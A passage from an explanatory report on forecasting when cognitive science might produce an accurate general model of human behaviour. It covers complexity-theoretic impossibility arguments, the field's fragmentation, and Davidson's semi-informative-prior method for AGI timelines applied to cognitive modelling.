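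Three years later, some of the same researchers and others applied a similar argument to machine learning. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science*, considered a method that receives examples of situations and human behaviour, and has to produce a program of limited size that behaves like a person slightly more often than chance. If 5 out of 100 possible responses would be human-like, guessing scores 5%, and the program has to beat that by only a small margin. They argue that even this is intractable, and the proof goes roughly as follows:

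1. Computer scientists have a problem that they already know to be hard. It involves a collection of questions with yes-or-no answers. Either some small program gets every answer right, or no small program does noticeably better than tossing a coin, and the task is to work out which.
2. Suppose somebody had a fast method for learning human behaviour from examples.
3. We could give that method the questions and answers instead. If the resulting program beat chance, a perfect small program would have to exist. If it didn't, there would be none.
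4. This would solve the hard problem quickly, so the fast learning method can't exist.

*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) objects to the third step. The hard problem can contain any pattern that a computer can generate quickly, but the method only had to learn human behaviour, which is far from arbitrary. People playing chess, for example, mostly make legal moves. A method could learn patterns like these and still fail completely on the hard problem.

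Guerzhoy also shows that the argument would rule out learning tasks that are known to be learnable. The mathematics stays the same if we replace "human behaviour" with "labels for the photographs in ImageNet", so it implies that learning to label those photographs is intractable, yet networks have done this well since 2012. The argument would even rule out learning to sort dark pictures from bright ones. Guerzhoy's article appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that had published the proof.

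The objection seems right. A 2024 report in the online journal Neerlandistiek on a talk by van Rooij says the theorem holds "without additional assumptions on the class of models", but anyone who builds a model makes such assumptions. In the example with 30 decisions, if each decision improves or worsens the model regardless of the others, a modeller can settle them one at a time in about half a minute.

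In 1998 computer scientists proved a similar result for proteins, showing that finding the best fold is intractable even in a very simplified model. Twenty-two years later, AlphaFold 2 accurately predicted the shapes of most natural proteins, because it only had to handle the proteins that evolution has produced.

Guerzhoy acknowledges that his objection doesn't show that human behaviour is easy to learn. The design of convolutional networks suited photographs, but nobody knows whether an equally suitable design exists for human behaviour in general. Centaur's results on laboratory tasks suggest that some human behaviour can be learned, but they can't refute a theorem about how difficulty grows with the size of the problem.

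Ozkirli (2025) makes a similar argument about the brain in *Computational complexity as a potential limitation on brain behaviour mapping*. Ozkirli suggests that complexity may limit attempts to match behaviour to brain activity, and that if it does, explaining one in terms of the other may be impossible. This would be a permanent obstacle to the most demanding kind of mechanistic model, but not to a model that only predicts what people do.

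### A field that stayed in pieces

The founders of cognitive science wanted to combine psychology, artificial intelligence, linguistics, philosophy, anthropology and neuroscience into a single field. In *What happened to cognitive science?* (2019), Rafael Núñez and colleagues argued that the field had not become a coherent discipline or produced a successful research programme in Lakatos's sense. They examined who published in the journal *Cognitive Science*, which journals its papers cited, where the staff of cognitive science departments had trained and what those departments taught. They found that psychology had come to dominate, anthropology had almost disappeared, and there was little agreement about what students should learn.

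Several published replies accepted much of the evidence but not the conclusion. Dedre Gentner agreed that experimental psychology had become too dominant, but argued that cognitive science is and should be pluralistic, so it doesn't need to merge into one discipline. Richard Cooper described the field as several research traditions working side by side. Rich and colleagues reached a similar view from their proofs.

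The study is good evidence about how the field is organised, but it doesn't measure whether the field's models have become more accurate. It also gives a lot of weight to one journal and to university departments with "cognitive science" in their names. Much of the work that improved predictions of people's choices after 2015 came from psychologists and computer scientists who published elsewhere.

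Poor organisation can only delay progress, and it is hard to say by how much. Weather forecasting also needed several kinds of expert, including mathematicians, physicists, programmers and satellite engineers. They didn't have to agree about much, because they were all trying to improve the same forecast. Cognitive scientists have never had a single prediction they were all trying to improve.

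## Can the historical record be turned into an estimate of the time remaining?

Forecasters often estimate how long a project will take by looking at a reference class, meaning similar projects that have already been tried. Daniel Kahneman described working on a school textbook with a team that expected to need about two more years but took another eight. After the team made its estimate, he asked its curriculum expert how similar teams had done. The expert recalled that about 40% had never finished and the others had taken seven to ten years.

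This method is harder to use on sciences because the estimate depends on which ones are included. Weather forecasting took 76 years to become useful and the prediction of single protein structures took 57. Based on their average of 66.5 years, an accurate model of cognition would have been due around 2022, counting from the start of cognitive science in 1956, and would now be overdue. But that average leaves out planetary motion, which took about 520 years, and earthquakes, which seismologists still can't predict after 142 years.

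A forecaster can record an unfinished case as "more than 142 years", though that can't be averaged with the finished ones. Three of the four sciences were still short of useful accuracy after 70 years, and one of those three, weather forecasting, reached it within the next 20. By that reasoning, cognitive science has a one-in-three chance of reaching it by 2046. That figure comes from three cases, all famous. Most failed projects never become famous, so almost any list drawn up from memory is too optimistic.

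How long a problem took to solve also depends on the starting date and the definition of success. Protein prediction took 57 years from Anfinsen's proposal but 43 from the first simulation of folding. Prospect theory already predicts the prices people put on simple lotteries about as well as anything can, so a psychologist who wanted only that could say the work was finished in 1992.

### Counting failed years

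In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, developed a method that makes these choices explicit. He wanted to know when someone would build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He asked what someone should expect if they had gone into isolation in 1956 and had since heard only how much effort was going into AI and that nobody had yet built AGI.

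He began with a rule from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. After m failures and no successes, the rule puts the chance of success on the next try at 1/(m + 2). AI researchers had failed for 64 years by 2020, so the chance for the next year was 1/66, and the chance of success by 2036 was 20%.

For an ambitious technology, the rule gives absurdly high chances of success: 50% in the first year and 91% within ten years. The result also depends on how much time we count as one try. The chance of success within ten years is 83% if each try lasts two years and 99% if each lasts a month.

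Davidson replaced Laplace's rule with a more general one that has four inputs:

- The first-trial probability is the chance of success on the first try. He chooses it together with the length of a try, so that switching from years to months makes no real difference.
- The number of virtual successes sets how slowly failures change the estimate. Suppose the chance starts at 1/100 a year. After 100 failed years it falls to 1/200 with one virtual success, 1/110 with ten, and 1/1,100 with a tenth of one. He prefers a number between 0.5 and 1.
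- The start date is when failures begin to count.
- A trial can be a calendar year, a 1% increase in the total years of work that researchers have done, or a 1% increase in the most computing power anyone has used to develop an AI system.

With one virtual success and a first-year probability of 1/X, the chance of success in the year after m failures is 1/(X + m). To get the chance of n more failures, we multiply the chances of failing in each year:

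(X + m − 1)/(X + m) × (X + m)/(X + m + 1) × … × (X + m + n − 2)/(X + m + n − 1)

The top of each fraction cancels the bottom of the one before it, which leaves (X − 1 + m)/(X − 1 + m + n). The chance of success within the next n years is therefore:

chance = n / (X − 1 + m + n)

For AGI, with X = 300, 64 failed years and 16 years to go, this is 16/379, or 4.2%.

### Where the 1 in 300 came from

The result depends most on the first-trial probability. Davidson estimated this probability from four reference classes and called all the arguments fairly weak.

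| Reference class | Evidence | First-year probability |
|---|---|---|
| Technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Eleven past successes took a median of 75 years | 1/50 if optimistic, 1/300 if conservative |
| Transformative technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | About ten such projects, of which he expected fewer than 0.5 to succeed in ten years | Below 1/100 |
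| Technologies that transformed work and society | Perhaps two in all of history | Below 1/130 |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | An unsolved one has about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved each year | About 1/170 |

He thought the first class was the most relevant and the mathematical conjectures the least. His supplement on the first class, *Don't rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying*, lists the successes. Physicists and engineers went from not knowing about the strong nuclear force to building an atom bomb in 15 years, while chemists took 82 years to get from Lavoisier's first list of elements to Mendeleev's periodic table. The successes took 78 years on average, which would suggest a first-year probability between 1/100 and 1/50.

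The supplement says that these examples are on the list because they succeeded, and it lowers the conservative estimate by a factor of 3 to allow for this. A probability of 1/300 means a 25% chance of success in the first 100 years. The factor of 3 is a judgement, since nobody had counted the failures. A list of ambitious goals that researchers in different fields set in, say, 1900, including the goals they failed to reach, would be a much better basis for the estimate.

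Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a friendly summary, says that the choice of reference classes makes a very big difference to the conclusions. (It also gives the first-trial probability as 4%, which is actually the resulting chance of AGI by 2036.)

Davidson got that 4% by counting calendar years. Counting researchers' work instead raised it to 8%, and counting computing power raised it to 15%, because both were growing fast. Combining these and allowing a 10% chance that AGI is impossible, Davidson estimated an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a plausible range from 1% to 18%, and a 20% chance by 2100.

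Some of his assumptions have already been tested. His cautious forecast was that the most expensive training run by 2036 would use $100 million of computing. In 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that GPT-4 had cost more than that to train. So more of the computing trials have happened, and sooner, than he cautiously assumed. He also calculated that his 8% would fall to 4.6% if 2025 ended without AGI. That year ended without any system that researchers generally accept as meeting his definition.

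The calendar-year version now gives 10/379, or 2.6%, for the ten years to 2036. The estimate has fallen while AI systems improved enormously, because the method uses only the amount of effort so far and the fact that it hasn't yet produced AGI. Davidson intended it as a starting point for people to adjust with other evidence, and by 2026 that evidence is far more informative than the starting point.

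### The same calculation for models of cognition

The calculations in this part are this report's own, not Davidson's. "Success" means a general model of behaviour that predicts people's responses in new tasks about as well as the noise ceiling allows. The table gives the chance of success within 20 years.

| First-year probability | From 1943 (83 failed years) | From 1956 (70 failed years) | From 2015 (11 failed years) |
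|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace's rule) | 19% | 22% | 63% |
| 1/11 | 18% | 20% | 49% |
| 1/100 | 10% | 11% | 15% |
| 1/300 | 5% | 5% | 6% |

The 1/11 row describes someone who gave even odds of success within the first ten years, which is roughly as optimistic as Simon's 1958 predictions. After 70 years of failure, that person's estimate is close to the one from Laplace's rule, because the failures now affect it more than the initial belief does. In the 1/300 row, the initial belief still has the larger effect.

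Moving the start from 1956 to 1943 hardly changes the estimate. Moving it to 2015, when modellers had both large data sets and ample computing power, changes an optimist's estimate a great deal but a sceptic's very little. The argument for a late start is that earlier failures are weak evidence of what people can do with better tools. When Davidson tried starting the clock for AGI in 5000 BC, he gave ancient years less weight because technology was advancing so slowly. Weighted by economic growth, almost seven thousand years counted as only 220 trials. An estimate that starts with Wundt's laboratory should likewise give less weight to the years before the first computers.

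The formula also gives the wait until the chance reaches 50%, which is X − 1 + m years. When m is counted from 1956, the wait is 71 years under Laplace's rule, 169 with a first-year probability of 1/100, and 369 with 1/300.

All of these figures assume that success is possible. Suppose instead that someone in 1956 gave a 20% chance that no such model could ever exist. Seventy years without success raise that chance, especially for someone who expected quick success. Under Laplace's rule, the most optimistic starting assumption, it rises to 95%, and the chance of success within the next 20 years drops from 22% to about 1%, the lowest of the three estimates. The chance of success drops from 11% to 7% if the first-year chance was 1/100, and from 5% to 4% if it was 1/300.

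### Objections to counting years

Researchers build on earlier results, so success was much less likely in 1957 than in 2017. The formula instead treats each year like a draw in a lottery and gives the first year the highest chance of success.

Davidson has three replies. First, a forecaster can start counting later, once success has become possible. Second, a forecaster can use a model in which several separate tasks must all be finished. This makes early success very unlikely, but if the single-task and multi-task models give the same chance of success over the first 100 years, their yearly chances are within a factor of two of each other after a few decades. The 4.2% chance of AGI by 2036 rose to 5.4% with two tasks and 6.9% with a hundred. Third, he argues that the results depend more on the inputs than on the idea of repeated trials, so another reasonable method with the same inputs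 would give a similar answer.

The reply about separate tasks works only because his model treats the number of remaining tasks as unknown. If we know that several remain, the estimate can fall sharply. In his own example with Laplace's rule, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 20% with one task left, 4% with two and 0.8% with three. We know that a general model of cognition still lacks several pieces, including how people understand stories and how they behave outside the laboratory. However, multiplying the chances for each piece assumes that progress on one is independent of progress on the others. That is too pessimistic, since better data or a better learning method could help with all of them.

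Another danger is counting the same evidence twice. Psychologists think minds are hard to model partly because 70 years of attempts have fallen short, so someone who lowers the first-year probability for this reason, and then lowers the estimate again for the 70 failures, has counted the failures twice. Davidson imagines a person in isolation to prevent this, because the first-year probability should reflect only what someone could have believed in 1956. But the failures still influence his choice, because one of his reasons for preferring values below 1/100 is that higher ones, combined with the failures so far, make it seem implausibly likely that AGI is impossible. For cognition, problems such as mimicry and people's changing methods justify choosing 1/300 only if they were foreseeable in 1956. Many such problems were not, which is a reason to prefer a value nearer 1/100.

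The economist Robin Hanson reviewed the work before publication. His *Review of "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2020) contrasts mathematical papers that state their key assumptions at the start with papers that scatter them throughout. A single percentage doesn't show how much evidence supports it. We would give heads a 50% chance both for a coin we had tested thousands of times and for a bent coin we had never seen. The percentages for cognition are much more like the one for the bent coin, because little evidence supports them.

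### Counting effort instead of years

A year in which five thousand people build cognitive models should perhaps count for more than a year in which fifty do, so Davidson also counts each 1% increase in researchers' total work as a trial. He uses percentages because if each researcher's year had the same unknown chance of success, and the field kept growing exponentially, the estimated chance of success in the next year would be just as high after a thousand years of failure.

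If a field grows at a constant rate, this method gives the same number of trials every year. His typical rate is 4.3% a year, the average growth in American research from 1930 to 2014. At that rate, researchers would do 1.3 times as much work in the next 20 years as in the field's entire history so far. AI grew at about 11%, which gave it roughly two and a half times as many trials a year as a typical field and raised his estimate for AGI from 4% to 8%.

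Nobody has a good count of cognitive modellers, but we can see how much it would matter by adjusting the numbers of past and future trials in the formula. With a start in 1956 and a first-year probability of 1/300:

| Growth of modelling effort | Chance within 20 years |
|---|---|
| Typical throughout | 5% |
| Twice the typical rate throughout | 8% |
| Typical until now, then twice as fast | 10% |
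| Typical until now, then half as fast | 3% |

Faster past growth in the number of attempts has opposing effects on the estimate, because it also means that more attempts have already failed. Faster growth from now on only shortens the estimated time remaining. Language models that write and test cognitive models could produce such growth if we count a thousand machine-written programs as a thousand people's attempts. That would overstate the growth, because the programs all draw on the same experiments, and those still need human volunteers.

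Computing power is a poor measure of effort here. Centaur's extra training took little of it (though Meta had used far more to train the underlying language model), so it is hard to argue that a shortage of chips is holding back a better model.

### Measuring how far the field has come

Davidson says his method is less useful when we can measure how much of the way to a goal we have come. For example, the number of transistors on a chip rose steadily for decades, so forecasters could extend the trend.

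Hanson tried this for AI by asking experts he met how far their own subfield had come towards human-level ability in the past 20 years, and whether progress was speeding up. A typical answer was 5 to 10%, with no acceleration. At that pace, covering the whole distance would take 200 to 400 years. The sample was small and informal, and the answers depended on each expert's idea of the whole distance. Melanie Mitchell, who studies analogies, said 5%. Language models now solve many of the letter puzzles she used in her research, although she has found that they do less well than people on altered versions. So even if her answer fairly described the previous 20 years, progress over the next ten was faster than it suggested.

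Measured accuracy is better evidence than opinion, and how it should change an estimate depends on the pattern.

If accuracy rises steadily, we can estimate the time remaining by extending the trend. Suppose models' completeness on a fixed set of new tasks rose from 40% to 60% in ten years. At two percentage points a year, they would reach 90% in another 15 years. By the same reasoning, weather forecasters can expect to predict roughly one day further ahead each decade. However, progress usually slows near the ceiling, and it can slow well before that, as it did for neural networks that predict the activity of monkey neurons.

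If accuracy is flat, extending the trend gives a forecast of "never", which would have been badly wrong for protein structure prediction in 2014. A flat stretch is better evidence of the kind of progress to expect. Suppose a field is equally likely to be one that improves steadily, with a clear gain in 90% of decades, or one that moves in jumps, with a clear gain in only 20% of them. After one flat decade, the chance that it moves in jumps rises from 50% to 89%. A field that moves in jumps still has a 36% chance of at least one jump in the next 20 years. A flat record should therefore make early success seem less likely, but still possible, and widen the range of plausible dates.

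To judge what a sudden rise in accuracy implies for other tasks, we need to know what caused it and whether they share that cause. The rise for gambles after 2015 owed much to large data sets, which is a reason to expect faster progress on other tasks where researchers can collect thousands of short answers, such as simple games. There is little reason to expect it for reading aloud, where the one big jump came mostly from theory. Extrapolating the rise for gambles would also be a mistake, because the best models of them are already close to the ceiling.

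Cognitive scientists have no fixed test across many tasks, so they can't yet say which pattern describes the field as a whole.

### Forecasts that name a date

Many people have named a year without doing this kind of analysis. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 dated predictions of human-level AI for *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). Over a third of the predictions put it 15 to 25 years after they were made. Experts' predictions looked much like those of non-experts, and predictions that had already failed looked much like current ones. If people predict human-level AI in about 20 years whether they are writing in 1960 or 2010, their dates are very weak evidence of when it will arrive, and they don't show that it is far off.

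Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, used a simulation instead in a 2014 paper on emulating a human brain. Each run picked random values for how much detail an emulation needs, how quickly computing gets cheaper, how much money a project has, and when scanning and neuroscience will be good enough. The emulation arrived when the last requirement was met. Among the runs that produced an emulation, the median arrival date was around 2060, and the middle half of the dates fell between the late 2040s and the mid-2070s.

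The simulation is useful because readers can disagree with one input at a time. But only computing power had a long, well-measured trend behind it, and the dates for neuroscience were largely guesses. Computing has kept improving since then, but mapping and recording whole mammal brains remain far off, so the prospects in recent assessments, such as the Allen Institute's, are still better for small animals than for people.

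The price of mapping gives a rough check. Between the maps of the worm and the young zebrafish, the price per neuron halved about every five and a half years, though two prices are weak evidence of a trend. Cutting the cost of a human map from today's $8 trillion or more to $1 billion would take 13 more halvings, or about 70 years at that rate. If the price halved every two years instead, it would take 26 years.
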